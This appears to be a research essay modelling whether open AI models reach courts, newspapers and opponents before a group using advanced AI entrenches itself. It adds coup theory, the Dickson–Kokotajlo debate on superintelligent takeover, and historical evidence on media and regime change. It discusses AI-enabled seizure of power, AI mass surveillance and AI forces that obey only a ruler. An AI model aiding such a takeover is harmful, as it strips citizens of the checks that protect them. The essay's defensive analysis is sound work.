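| The company and the group start using the model | −3 | 1 January |
| The company releases it to the public | −1 | 1 March |
| The group makes its first open move | 0 | 1 April |
| An open model reaches the same level | 3 | 1 July |
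| Working use, if defenders only replace an older model | 4 | 1 August |
| Working use, if defenders start from nothing | 15 | 1 July of the next year |

With the typical estimate of 12 months for first adoption, R = 2 + 4 + 12 − 3 = 15 months. An institution that already runs an open model might replace it with a better one in a month, the fast estimate, which gives R = 2 + 4 + 1 − 3 = 4 months.

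The holding time applies only to people who had the model before the public did. Army officers who subscribe to the closed service on its release day get the model at the same time as everyone else, so for them R = L + A − S. With the same three-month head start, R would be 13 months for first adoption and two months for a replacement.

The head start applies only to the model the group began with. If the insiders get a better model on the day they move, R for that model would be 18 months for first adoption and seven months for a replacement.

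### Comparing catch-up with real seizures of power

The cases below, none of which involved advanced AI, show how long different routes to power have taken, and so how much time defenders might have.

| Case | T | If R is 15 months | If R is 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guinea-Bissau's coup, to the new president's oath | 1 day | 15 months late | 4 months late |
| Germany, to the Enabling Act | 1.7 months | 13 months late | 2 months late |
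| Germany, to Hitler's takeover of the presidency | 18 months | 3 months early | 14 months early |
| El Salvador, to the end of term limits | 51 months | 36 months early | 47 months early |
| Google, from its founding to 80% of US searches | 132 months | 117 months early | 128 months early |

Germany appears twice in the table because the answer depends on which event counts as entrenchment. On 30 May 1933, four months after Hitler became chancellor, the Enabling Act was already ten weeks old, but other parties were still legal for another six weeks. By 30 April 1934, fifteen months after he became chancellor, the only lawful way to remove him was for President Hindenburg to dismiss him. A newspaper or an opposition party could have done little with an excellent new model by then, even though the table counts that date as three months before entrenchment.

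It is therefore better to measure T separately for each institution that is supposed to use the model. Even a four-month lag would have been far too long for El Salvador's constitutional court, which was captured on the first evening, while journalists and opposition parties had years.

Defenders also need time to act on what a model helps them find. South Korea's Constitutional Court took almost four months to remove Yoon after the assembly impeached him, even with plenty of public evidence. If a German court had needed four months after the 15 months, it would have finished a month after Hitler took over the presidency.

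### Allowing for uncertainty

Nobody knows T or R in advance, so a comparison of two fixed numbers is too neat. A simple way to allow for this is to treat both as exponential waiting times, with the constant rates that Commey's model used. If T and R are also independent, the chance that catch-up comes first is

mean T / (mean T + mean R)

Catch-up happens at a rate of 1/(mean R) per month and consolidation at a rate of 1/(mean T) per month. The chance that catch-up happens first is its rate divided by the sum of the two rates, which simplifies to the expression above.

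If a takeover lasts 24 months on average, the chance that open models catch up before it ends is 24/39, or about 62%, when R averages 15 months, and 24/28, or about 86%, when R averages four months. For a coup that lasts a week on average (a quarter of a month), the chance is about 2% when R averages 15 months and about 6% when it averages four.

Even 6% is much too high for a coup. With an exponential waiting time, the most likely moment for an event is right at the start, so the formula assumes that some defenders get lucky and have a new model working within days. In reality they have to wait for the open model, then install it, then test it, and luck with one step doesn't remove the others. Suppose R consists of three such steps of equal average length, each with its own exponential waiting time. Catch-up then comes first only if all three steps finish before consolidation does, and the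 chance is

(mean T / (mean T + mean R/3))³

| Average T | Average R | Chance with one step | Chance with three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 15 months | 2% | 0.01% |
| 1 week | 4 months | 6% | 0.4% |
| 24 months | 15 months | 62% | 57% |
| 24 months | 4 months | 86% | 85% |

The extra steps barely affect the slow takeover, but they reduce the chance of catching up during a coup to almost nothing.

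Both versions treat R as an exponential waiting time, which can't be negative. A long, secret preparation can make R negative, so they are too pessimistic about catch-up for plots prepared this way.

T and R may not be independent either. Insiders at an AI company could hold back its next public release while they consolidate, and a new government could seize a court's servers. Either step would lengthen R in the cases where T is short. But an emergency can also make defenders faster, as it did at Hugging Face in July.

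### The inputs that matter most

The next table starts from a 24-month takeover with R at 15 months and changes one input at a time. The one-step formula gives 62% for this starting case. The ranges roughly match the estimates in earlier sections, except for the head start, whose range is a guess.

| Input | Range in months | Chance that catch-up comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Holding time (H) | 0 to 5 | 65% to 57% |
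| Release lag (L) | 2 to 8 | 65% to 56% |
| Adoption lag (A) | 1 to 24 | 86% to 47% |
| Head start (S) | 0 to 12 | 57% to 80% |
| Consolidation time (T) | 0.25 to 132 | 2% to 90% |

T matters most by a wide margin because it ranges from days to more than a decade. Defenders have little control over it, except where they can slow a takeover through courts, strikes or votes.

The adoption lag, A, matters most of the delays that make up R. Cutting a month from H, L or A has the same effect, but A has many more months to cut. If open developers released every model on the same day as its closed counterpart, the chance that catch-up arrives before consolidation ends would rise from 62% to 69%. If institutions instead halved their adoption lag to six months and the release lag, L, stayed at four, the chance would rise to 73%. Public debate about open models is mostly about L, which is easier to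 measure.

No realistic improvement in H or L helps in a coup. A week-long coup leaves time for catch-up only if R is already close to zero when it begins.

### When expected catch-up deters a plotter

Catch-up can also affect a power grab that never happens. Suppose a plotter values success at 10, failure at −5 and carrying on as before at 3. An attempt that succeeds with probability *p* is worth

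10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5

This is more than 3 only if *p* is above 8/15, or about 53%.

Now suppose the plotter has a 65% chance of success if defenders don't catch up before consolidation ends, and a 35% chance if they do. If defenders catch up in time with probability *c*, the overall chance of success is 0.65 − 0.30*c*, which falls below 53% once *c* is above 39%. The 65% and 35% are invented, but they show how the decision depends on the speed of catch-up.

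A plotter planning a 24-month takeover would be deterred, since the one-step formula puts the chance of success at about 47% if R is 15 months and 39% if R is four months. A plotter planning a one-week coup would go ahead, with a chance of about 65% if R is 15 months and 63% if R is four months.

The formula also implies that the prospect of catch-up deters plans that take longer than about nine and a half months if R is 15 months, or longer than about two and a half months if R is four months. Faster adoption therefore protects against many more kinds of takeover, but it also gives plotters a reason to choose quicker ones.

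A coup is quicker, but it needs soldiers and fails much more often than an elected leader's self-coup. A president who gives up on a slow takeover for fear of better-equipped opponents may not be able to stage a coup instead.

Deterrence also depends on whether plotters expect a court's software to matter. Officers trying to guess which side other commanders will take may never think about it.

### When a closing lead brings an attempt forward

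The prospect of catch-up can also make a plotter hurry. Suppose a president with the same payoffs has a 60% chance of success today but expects it to fall to 30% next year as auditors and courts get better tools. An attempt is worth 4 today and −0.5 next year, while doing nothing is worth 3, so the president does best by acting now. If the odds weren't expected to fall, the president might have waited to appoint a few more friendly generals and then acted with a 75% chance of success, or might have lost office before trying.

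Catch-up may also make doing nothing less attractive. If better-equipped investigators would uncover the president's corruption, doing nothing might be worth only 1, and the break-even chance of success would fall from 53% to 40%. A president with a 50% chance, who would otherwise have left the constitution alone, would then have a reason to attack it.

Political scientists have studied this pattern in war. War destroys things that both sides value, so in principle there is always some settlement that both would prefer. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that one reason states still fail to reach one is that a rising state can't credibly promise not to use its strength later. A declining rival that doesn't expect to be attacked may still attack while it can, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later.

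Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism explains several kinds of conflict, and he lists mounting a coup among the ways in which a temporarily strong side can lock in its advantage. In general, bargaining breaks down if power shifts in one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. In a simple version, fighting destroys a fraction *d* of what is at stake, and the declining side's chance of winning is about to fall by Δ. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining side prefers to fight now when

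Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

If fighting would destroy 10% of what is at stake, a fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough to rule out a settlement. The president in the example faces a fall of 30 points, so fighting would have to destroy about 23% for a settlement to be possible.

The president's opponents could try to prevent the attempt by offering an amnesty. But once they are stronger they may want to withdraw it, and the president knows this. Promises inside a country are easier to enforce than promises between states, since an amnesty can be made law and upheld in court. A later legislature can still repeal it, and a president who plans to capture the courts is unlikely to rely on them for protection.

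Powell's result also suggests that pace matters, because only a large and rapid shift causes a breakdown. If courts, auditors and newspapers adopted better models one after another over several years, each step might be too small to be worth fighting over. But if the government announced that every ministry would switch to a new anti-corruption system on 1 January, a corrupt leader would have a reason to act before then.

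Fearon acknowledged limits to this logic. German leaders in 1914 accepted a serious risk of a wider war partly because they feared Russia's growing army. But they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so he thought it hard to argue that the preventive motive caused the war by itself. It made them more willing to take risks that they also had other reasons to take. A leader who already wants to stay in office illegally may be in a similar position.

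A widening lead can provoke people too. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to states that see a rival getting close to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. They may strike before the rival has it, because they couldn't trust any promise the rival made about how it would use that power. By the same reasoning, generals who saw a president about to acquire an army of obedient machines might stage a coup first. In that unusual case, slow catch-up would cause a power grab by the people left behind.

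### Evidence from rulers who divide their forces

Research on coups offers a rough test of whether better defences deter attempts or provoke them. Many rulers protect themselves from the army by setting up a second armed force, such as a presidential guard, a practice political scientists call counterbalancing. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, studied its effects using data on security forces in many countries and 16 case studies. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced, mainly because some soldiers then had a reason to resist. But these rulers did not face fewer attempts, and an attempt became more likely in the year after a ruler created a new force.

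In De Bruin's data, the number of attempts didn't fall when the success rate did. This counts against the deterrence argument, because a lower chance of success should have put off some plotters if they weighed their chances as in the calculation above. It also counts against Capozza's view that plotters adjust the number of attempts until the success rate returns to its previous level.

Officers seeing their opportunity closing could explain the rise in coup attempts after a new force appears, but a ruler may also create the force because a coup already seems likely. De Bruin also points to resentment and anger within the armed forces, according to Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*. AI for civilian defenders would probably provoke soldiers much less than a rival force would, because a court that buys a server does not compete with the army for money and status. However,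 it might provoke a president whose records the court intends to search.

The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* adds that military strength was only weakly related to coup success and to counterbalancing, so it doesn't seem to explain the results. The results suggest that open models catching up would more reliably make a power grab fail than prevent the attempt.

### The argument over models a year behind

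Andrew Dickson and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed in 2025 about whether open models would matter once AI progress became very fast. Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project and co-wrote its scenario *AI 2027*, in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. In *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t …*, Dickson (2025) complained that the scenario mentioned open source only once, in passing. Dickson used an estimate that open models were then about a year behind closed ones, and asked why, if a closed model in early 2028 was frightening, nobody would need to worry when anyone could download its equal in early 2029.

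Kokotajlo replied in the comments that a year is a long time in AI even now, and that during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI, it is "so long that it means irrelevance". He thought that in 2028 a minor laboratory might release an open equivalent of the scenario's February 2027 model. But by then, he argued, a vast number of superintelligent systems would be working in the economy and the armed forces. They would probably discover a terrorist group using the open model to build a biological weapon, and if they didn't, they would know how to limit the damage. He said more than once that he was not confident about this.

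Dickson asked for research to support the claim of irrelevance. Kokotajlo said it followed from how fast AI improves in the scenario, and pointed to the scenario's published research. He also thought that in the version where nobody slows down, the leading project would strike first at any rival that posed a real threat, but that probably no rival would pose one.

They were arguing about terrorists and runaway AI, but Kokotajlo's reply also applies to courts and newspapers. Surveillance that could find a hidden weapons laboratory could also find an underground newspaper, and a government that could neutralise a terrorist's year-old model could also neutralise one used by its opponents.

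The three-step formula can test both positions. The table keeps H at two months and S at three, and compares a release lag of four months with Dickson's figure of 12 months.

| Average T | First adoption, L = 4 | First adoption, L = 12 | Replacement, L = 4 | Replacement, L = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5% | 2% | 33% | 8% |
| 24 months | 57% | 44% | 85% | 63% |

If a group with superintelligence could entrench itself within about three months, Kokotajlo is close to right, because a model that trails by a year would almost never arrive in time. If the group needed two years, such a model would arrive in time in roughly half of cases, and Dickson is right that nobody should leave it out. So they disagree mostly about T, the time the group needs to entrench itself. The table favours Dickson in one respect, because it counts defenders as caught up once they match the group's opening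 model. During an intelligence explosion, the group would have moved far beyond that model by then.

Dickson returned to the question in February 2026. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* argues that closed models are not far enough ahead to neutralise open ones. Early signs that AI could help people make biological weapons had already appeared, but the "army of superintelligences" had not. Dickson also doubted that any one country could put the world under surveillance in weeks or months, because other countries would have to cooperate. The need for cooperation is a good reason to expect a long T for world domination, but a much weaker reason to expect one for a power grab inside a single country, where the government already controls the police and the telephone network.

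In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a technological lead of between four months and three years might be enough to take over the world if progress ran 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution. He reasoned that a 30-year lead would have been enough in that era, so a proportionally shorter lead would be enough if progress were faster. Kokotajlo himself found a weak point in this argument.

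In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means "decisive strategic advantage"), he later withdrew a key step because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead. He compared two projects that keep their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating one after the other onto a motorway. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays the same number of seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from public ideas, like a strong wind pushing both cars, the gap in seconds shrinks.

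The correction doesn't refute his reply to Dickson, which assumes that the leading project's own AI produces most of the progress and that this progress stays private. But if the methods spread, a one-year lag probably wouldn't last.

In an interview recorded in July, Kokotajlo proposed that AI companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models and avoid intelligence explosions, so that other companies and countries can catch up (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). His median estimate was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. He thus treats catch-up as worth having, provided that something slows the leader down. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that his group, the AI Futures Project, published that month, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The group puts the chance of such an agreement at 5–20%.

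Openness on that scale would shorten both H and L. If it cut their total from six months to two, R would still be 11 months for a court starting from nothing. For a court that could replace its model in a month, R would be zero, and the court would have a comparable model working on the day of the first open move.

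## Whether new communication technology helped opponents of entrenched regimes

In the timing model, an open AI model is too late if it reaches defenders after a regime has become entrenched. But a technology that arrives late might still help people weaken or remove the regime. Television, cassettes, mobile phones and social media all spread in countries whose rulers already controlled the courts, the army and the press, so they are the closest historical test of this.

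### What opponents and rulers gain

People can use a new communication channel to learn what their rulers hide, such as corruption, and to see that others share their views. People who dislike a regime face much the same problem as officers deciding whether to join a coup, because acting alone is much more dangerous than acting with thousands of others. Once they decide to act, they can use the channel to organise, for instance by spreading the time and place of a march.

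Rulers can use the same channel to identify organisers, distract people with entertainment and turn opponents against each other with false rumours. Edmond (2011), in *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, modelled which side gains. As in the model of coups described earlier, a regime of strength θ falls if the share of people who act against it is greater than θ. The regime knows its own strength and can pay to exaggerate it by an amount *a*. News outlets give a weight *r* to the truth and the rest to pleasing the regime, so their average report of its strength is

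θ + (1 − *r*)*a*

If the regime's true strength is 0.4 and it exaggerates by 0.3, fairly honest outlets (*r* = 0.9) report 0.43, while servile ones (*r* = 0.2) report 0.64. People know that the reports are inflated but can't tell by how much, because regimes of different strengths exaggerate by different amounts. Adding more outlets gives everyone a more precise reading of the same inflated figure, so more people conclude that the regime is too strong to attack.

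In Edmond's model, once information is plentiful, having more of it helps the regime, but making it more reliable hurts the regime by twice as much for the same percentage change. A technology that gave people 10% more information would therefore leave the regime worse off only if it also made the information more than about 5% more reliable. Edmond contrasts the subsidised radios of Nazi Germany, which brought people more news from sources the regime controlled, with social media, which brings people more news from sources a regime controls less.

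### Effects on opinion

The broadest study of opinion, *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019), covers third-generation (3G) mobile networks, the first that let people browse the web freely and upload videos from their phones. It used Gallup surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017 to compare regions of the same country that got 3G at different times. In the average region, 39% of people gained access over the decade, and the share with confidence in the national government fell by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%. FREE Policy Briefs' *Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet* (2021) equates the effect on government approval with that of a 2.2-percentage-point rise in national unemployment.

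Regions that got 3G early might have lost confidence in the government anyway. To test this, Guriev and colleagues predicted coverage from lightning strikes, which damage phone equipment and slow the building of networks but have no obvious direct effect on trust in politicians. The result was similar. Confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without the internet, did not change.

People lost confidence in their government only where it did not censor the internet, and they lost more where it controlled newspapers and television. This is encouraging for opponents of a ruler who controls the traditional media and leaves the internet alone, but not if the ruler controls both. The least corrupt governments gained approval, which suggests that people were learning something true about their rulers.

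According to *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009), West German television had the opposite effect in East Germany. Hills and distance kept the signal out of most of the Dresden district, so where people lived largely determined whether they could watch. Kern and Hainmueller used once-secret surveys of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, from the winter before the Berlin Wall fell. About 64% of respondents in the Dresden district never watched West German television, compared with 2% elsewhere.

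Access to the broadcasts *increased* support for the communist regime by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale. It also raised satisfaction with leisure by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, which fits Kern and Hainmueller's explanation that foreign entertainment made life under communism more bearable. Records of applications to emigrate support the survey results. Within the Dresden district, counties without reception had more than twice the application rate of counties with at least partial reception.

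The same broadcasts could still hurt the regime when they contradicted it on something important. In the summer and autumn of 1989, thousands of East Germans were leaving through neighbouring countries while state television censored the news. *Sometimes Less Is More* (Gläßel and Paula, 2020) found that people disapproved of this censorship if they could compare the official version with Western reports. The evidence comes from weekly surveys about state television, so it measures disapproval of the news more directly than support for the regime.

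People who can get around censorship may still not read uncensored news, so access alone may have little effect. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave two-thirds of about 1,400 university students in Beijing 18 months of free access to a tool for bypassing internet censorship. They also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news, first with newsletters and then with quizzes that paid small prizes. Without encouragement, fewer than 5% used the tool to read foreign news, according to Stanford SCCEI's summary of the experiment, *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*

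The encouraged students went from spending almost no time on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the prizes stopped. Their trust in the Chinese government was 21% lower than that of students without uncensored access, and they were 64% more likely to plan to attend graduate school abroad. But little of what they learned reached other people. When a student had read about a censored event, a roommate who didn't read foreign news was about 13 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculated that with demand this low and information spreading this slowly, China's censorship could survive even if many people got uncensored access.

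### Effects on protest

*Liberation Technology* (Manacorda and Tesei, 2019) studied mobile phones and protests across Africa from 1998 to 2012. It compared areas about 55 kilometres wide within the same country, and used lightning, which slows the spread of coverage, to separate the effect of coverage from other differences. On average, coverage had no effect on protests. But when a country's economic growth fell by four percentage points, protests per person rose by 8–23% more in places with full coverage than in places with none. The effect was especially strong in non-democratic countries and where the state had captured the traditional media.

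Manacorda and Tesei used surveys to help explain the result. When the share of people protesting rose by ten percentage points, each person became about 6.5 points more likely to join. People with mobile phones seemed to respond more strongly both to bad economic conditions and to what others were doing. The phones appear to have amplified existing grievances without creating new ones.

In Russia, social media increased protest without turning people against the government. Pavel Durov founded the social network VK in 2006, soon after studying at Saint Petersburg State University. Its first users were mostly his fellow students, and it then spread faster in their home towns. In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) studied the December 2011 protests against electoral fraud by comparing cities that had sent students to the university in Durov's time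 with cities that had sent them a few years earlier or later. A 10% increase in VK users raised the chance of a protest in a city by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%.

VK probably brought people out to protest by helping them coordinate, rather than by spreading information critical of the government, since cities with more VK users also gave the government more votes. Activists set up VK groups for almost every protest, and protests were smaller where users were split between VK and Facebook, even though people discussed the fraud on both. VK had no visible effect on protest until the number of users in a city passed a threshold.

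The size of the effect is less certain than it first seemed. In *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”* (Enikolopov and colleagues, 2023), the economists disclosed that 58 of the 625 cities had the wrong coordinates. With the correct ones, the link between Durov's fellow students and VK use became too weak to support the main estimates. They attribute this to two control variables, the distances to Moscow and Saint Petersburg, which were almost perfectly correlated. Using driving distances instead restored the original conclusions. The correction hardly changed the direct link between the home towns of Durov's fellow students and protests, which is the best reason to think the effect is real.

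West German television made no measurable difference to the protests that helped end communist rule in East Germany. Charles Crabtree, David Darmofal and Holger Kern combined a map of signal strength with police and other records of 2,734 protests between September 1989 and March 1990. According to Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015), counties without the signal were no less likely to have protests than similar counties with it.

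The internet's effect on protests may depend on whether they have already begun. In *The Internet and Political Protest in Autocracies* (2019), Nils Weidmann and Espen Geelmuyden Rød found that protests start less often where more people have internet access. But once a protest has begun, the internet helps keep it going and makes it more likely to spread to other places, according to a review from the Peace Research Institute Oslo. A regime that watches its networks carefully may be able to stop many protests at the planning stage but still struggle with those that begin.

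### From protest to a change of ruler

There is much less evidence that any of these technologies changed who governed. *Empowering activists or autocrats?*, an earlier paper by Rød and Weidmann, found that the spread of the internet had no effect on whether autocracies moved towards democracy. It also found that regimes determined to prevent independent public debate were more likely to introduce the internet, presumably because they expected to control it. The analysis covered 1993 to 2010, and *Autocracy and Resistance in the Internet Age* objects that much such research used data from before social media became widespread.

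Changes of ruler are also harder to study than changes in opinion. Researchers can compare thousands of towns that got a technology at different times, but all the towns in a country have the same ruler. Comparisons between towns can miss an effect that reaches everyone at once. On the evening of 9 November 1989, an East German official mistakenly announced that people could cross the border immediately. West German television then reported that the gates in the Berlin Wall were open when most were still closed. Crowds gathered at the crossings, and border guards let them through. Television probably mattered a great deal that night, even if it didn't affect which counties had protests.

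Elections let public opinion affect who holds power more directly. Guriev and colleagues examined 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies and found that a decade of 3G expansion reduced governing parties' vote share by 4.7 percentage points in an average region. Populist parties were the only opposition parties to gain. They also cite a study finding that broadband helped to end the Malaysian ruling coalition's 40-year monopoly on power. The coalition lost its two-thirds majority in 2008 but governed for another ten years. Malaysia's elections were unfair in many ways, but the opposition could win seats and votes affected the result.

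**Iran.** The cassette tape is the best-known case of a technology that arrived after a ruler was entrenched and helped to remove him. Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the shah, had been on the throne for over twenty years when Philips introduced the compact cassette in 1963. A year later he exiled Ruhollah Khomeini, a cleric who had attacked his rule. Khomeini settled in Iraq, where he recorded sermons that travellers smuggled into Iran. Supporters copied them on ordinary tape recorders and passed them on through mosques and bazaars. More than half of Iranian adults couldn't read, so tapes reached people that leaflets couldn't. The shah's censors could close newspapers, but tape recorders were hard to ban because people also used them to play music.

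After Khomeini moved to France in October 1978, his aides sent new messages to Tehran by telephone, and supporters there recorded and copied them. Strikes that autumn cut oil production, the government's main source of income. The shah left on 16 January 1979, and Khomeini returned on 1 February. The army declared itself neutral on 11 February, which ended the old government.

*Small Media, Big Revolution* (1994), by Annabelle Sreberny-Mohammadi and Ali Mohammadi, argues that cassettes and leaflets were powerful because they spread through the mosques, a religious network that people trusted and that already reached most of the country. The shah's secular opponents could also buy tape recorders, but they had no comparable network. The technology helped to overthrow one entrenched regime, but it did not give Iranians a way to remove the one that replaced it.

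East Germany's government adapted to West German television after failing to block it. After the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, communist youth squads tore down hundreds of aerials that pointed west, but this was so unpopular that the government soon gave up. By the 1980s, 85–90% of East Germans regularly watched West German television, and some towns with poor reception were putting up illegal satellite dishes. Officials in one such town reported that residents had since become more positive about the regime and had withdrawn all their applications to emigrate. In August 1988 the leadership allowed almost all private satellite dishes, according to Kern and Hainmueller. The policy may have kept people calmer for a time, but the regime collapsed 15 months later, when the Soviet Union would no longer send troops to save it.

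Russia's government took control of the network that had helped its opponents. *Social media and protest participation* (Enikolopov and colleagues, 2023) cautions that the 2011 protests caught the government unprepared, and that a government that expects social media to increase protest can counteract the effect. Vladimir Putin won the presidential election three months after the protests. In 2014 Durov lost control of VK to businessmen close to the Kremlin. In 2025 the government required sellers of new phones to install Max, a messaging app that VK had developed. A social network's owner can change how it works for all its users, whereas the shah could not alter the tapes people already had.

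### Nepal and the internet shutdowns of 2025 and 2026

On 4 September 2025 Nepal's government ordered a block on 26 social media platforms that had not registered with it, including Facebook, YouTube and WhatsApp. Young people were already sharing videos about the luxurious lives of politicians' children, and TikTok, which had registered, stayed available. On 8 September police killed 19 people at protests against the ban and corruption. The government lifted the ban that night, but the next day protesters burned the parliament building and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned. Members of a group with more than 100,000 users on Discord, a chat service, then discussed and voted on an interim leader. Their choice, the former chief justice Sushila Karki, took office on 12 September after talks involving the president and the army.

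Nepal shows how fast people can organise with tools they already use, but it is weak evidence about entrenched regimes because Oli led an elected coalition and could have lost office at the next election. The platforms had been popular for years, and the government's attempt to remove them helped bring people onto the streets.

Governments with a firmer hold on power have cut off the whole internet and survived:

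| Country | What the government did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Tanzania, October 2025 | Shut down the internet for about five days from election day | Security forces killed many protesters, and the president took office again with an official 98% of the vote |
| Uganda, January 2026 | Shut down the internet two days before an election | Yoweri Museveni, president since 1986, won a seventh term |
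| Iran, January 2026 | Cut almost all internet access during nationwide protests | Security forces killed thousands of people and suppressed the protests |

These cases don't prove that the shutdowns saved the governments, all of which were also willing to use force. Egypt cut off the internet in January 2011, and Edmond's data show that Google's services were unavailable there for five days. President Hosni Mubarak still fell two weeks after the shutdown began. Shutdowns also hurt the governments that order them. When the Taliban cut off Afghanistan's internet in September 2025, the shutdown disrupted banking and flights, and service returned after two days.

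In Madagascar, young people used social media to organise protests against water and power cuts in September 2025, but soldiers decided the outcome. The president, Andry Rajoelina, dismissed his government and fled the country only after an elite army unit joined the protesters on 11 October. The unit's commander, whom the protesters had not chosen, took power on 14 October. The same unit had helped Rajoelina to seize power in 2009.

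### How far the comparison holds for AI models

Phones and social networks mainly carry messages, while an AI model can also search leaked accounts for a minister's hidden companies, translate testimony or draft a legal challenge. This makes it useful to the first person who has it, whereas VK affected protests only after enough people in a city had joined. An open model that arrived late could therefore help a small newsroom in exile long before it was widely used. But it would do little by itself to show people that their neighbours also want the government to go. The newsroom would still need an audience and a channel that the regime hadn't closed to do that.

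Open models can also run offline. A compressed model with 8 billion parameters takes up about four gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop. During Iran's shutdown, such a model could have kept transcribing and sorting videos of shootings, but its user would still have needed a way to share the results. In Uganda, many people prepared for the shutdown by downloading Bitchat, an app that passes messages directly between nearby phones by Bluetooth. An offline model and an offline messaging app would be more useful together than either alone.

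The comparison with cassettes is too optimistic for the most capable models. Tape recorders were cheap and easy to hide, but the server that Kimi K3.1 Pro needs is expensive, and police could easily seize one inside the country. Opponents abroad could run the model more safely, but people inside the country would lose access whenever the government cut the connection. They could use smaller models instead, though these would be weaker than the government's.

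AI also does more for surveillance than earlier technologies did. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in a country of 16 million people, and even they couldn't read everything. If each of those people now wrote or spoke 3,000 words a day that the state could record, and a small model could read a million words for 20 cents, reading all of it would cost about $10,000 a day. A government with no AI industry could download an open model to do this, so releasing the weights would help poor dictatorships as well as their opponents.

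As in Chen and Yang's experiment, people may not use a new tool for politics even when they can. Many would use an open model mainly for schoolwork, business or entertainment, and if it made their lives easier, it might make a regime more tolerable, as West German television did. An open model can also carry its developer's censorship. Many leading open models are Chinese, and DeepSeek's R1 avoided questions about subjects like the Tiananmen Square massacre. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a retrained version that answered them. Open weights made this possible, but users had to know about the uncensored version and want it.

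AI could make the last step, from protest to a change of ruler, harder. The Iranian army declared itself neutral, the East German border guards let the crowds through, and the unit in Madagascar changed sides. Communication technology could not have forced them to do so, although it may have shown them how many people opposed the government. If the ruler's forces were AI systems that obeyed only the ruler, they might not stand aside even for a very large protest.

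## Whether captured institutions can be won back

Rulers who have taken over the courts and the press still lose power fairly often. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg uses thousands of experts to score countries' level of democracy. Its paper *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) counts 98 recoveries among 204 completed declines in those scores between 1900 and 2022, or 48%. The version published in 2025 puts the share at 52% (102 of 198 declines, according to a later talk by Nord), and at 73% for the last 30 years.

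### How V-Dem counts a reversal

The count uses an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1. A decline, which V-Dem calls an episode of autocratization, starts when a country's score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and it qualifies if the total fall reaches 0.10. The decline ends when the score has barely moved for five years or has clearly started to rise. V-Dem treats a decline and a later rise as one reversal, or "U-turn", if the rise is at least 0.10 and begins within five years of the decline's end. Argentina's military government of 1966–73 counts because the recovery began five years after the decline stopped, but the harsher dictatorship of 1976–83 doesn't because the gap was six years.

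In the average reversal, the score fell for 2.9 years, stayed low for 2.4 and rose for 3.7, so the recovery began a little over five years after the decline started. A court that needed 15 months to start using an open model, as in the earlier example, would have had it before the average decline ended. But the average covers events as different as military coups and the German occupation of Denmark, so it is a poor guide to any one kind of takeover.

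The 73% also excludes declines that were still under way. In the 2024 version, 32 of the 46 declines completed since the mid-1990s had turned around, but another 40 were unfinished. If none of those 40 ended in recovery, the share would be 37% instead of 70%. Long declines are the most likely to be unfinished at any given date, so the 73% overrepresents quick reversals.

In 95% of the reversals, the country was an autocracy at its lowest point. This is partly because 54 of the 98 began as autocracies, but 39 of the 44 that began as democracies also became autocracies before they recovered. Nord and colleagues suggest that leaders can attack several checks on their power in quick succession, while rebuilding those checks takes many institutions working together. Opponents also often have to wait for the next election, and a leader can do most of the damage before then.

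Long declines seem much harder to reverse. V-Dem's January 2025 policy brief *U-turns* reported that no democracy, except possibly Bolivia, had broken down and then regained its former level of democracy after declining for more than a decade. It called reversal after that point "close to impossible". When the brief came out, Hungary's democracy had been declining for about 15 years.

### Recoveries that did not last

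*The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) argues that these figures are too optimistic. In 36 of the 68 reversals that restored a country's earlier score, the country was not a democracy either before or after. The paper therefore looks only at countries that returned to democracy, and checks whether they kept the level they had regained for at least five years. About 82% did before 1994, but nearly 90% have failed to since then. The only two recent successes, Mali and Malawi, both stopped being democracies in the sixth year. The paper's case counts don't quite match its percentages, but either way only two of about 20 recoveries since 1994 lasted five years.

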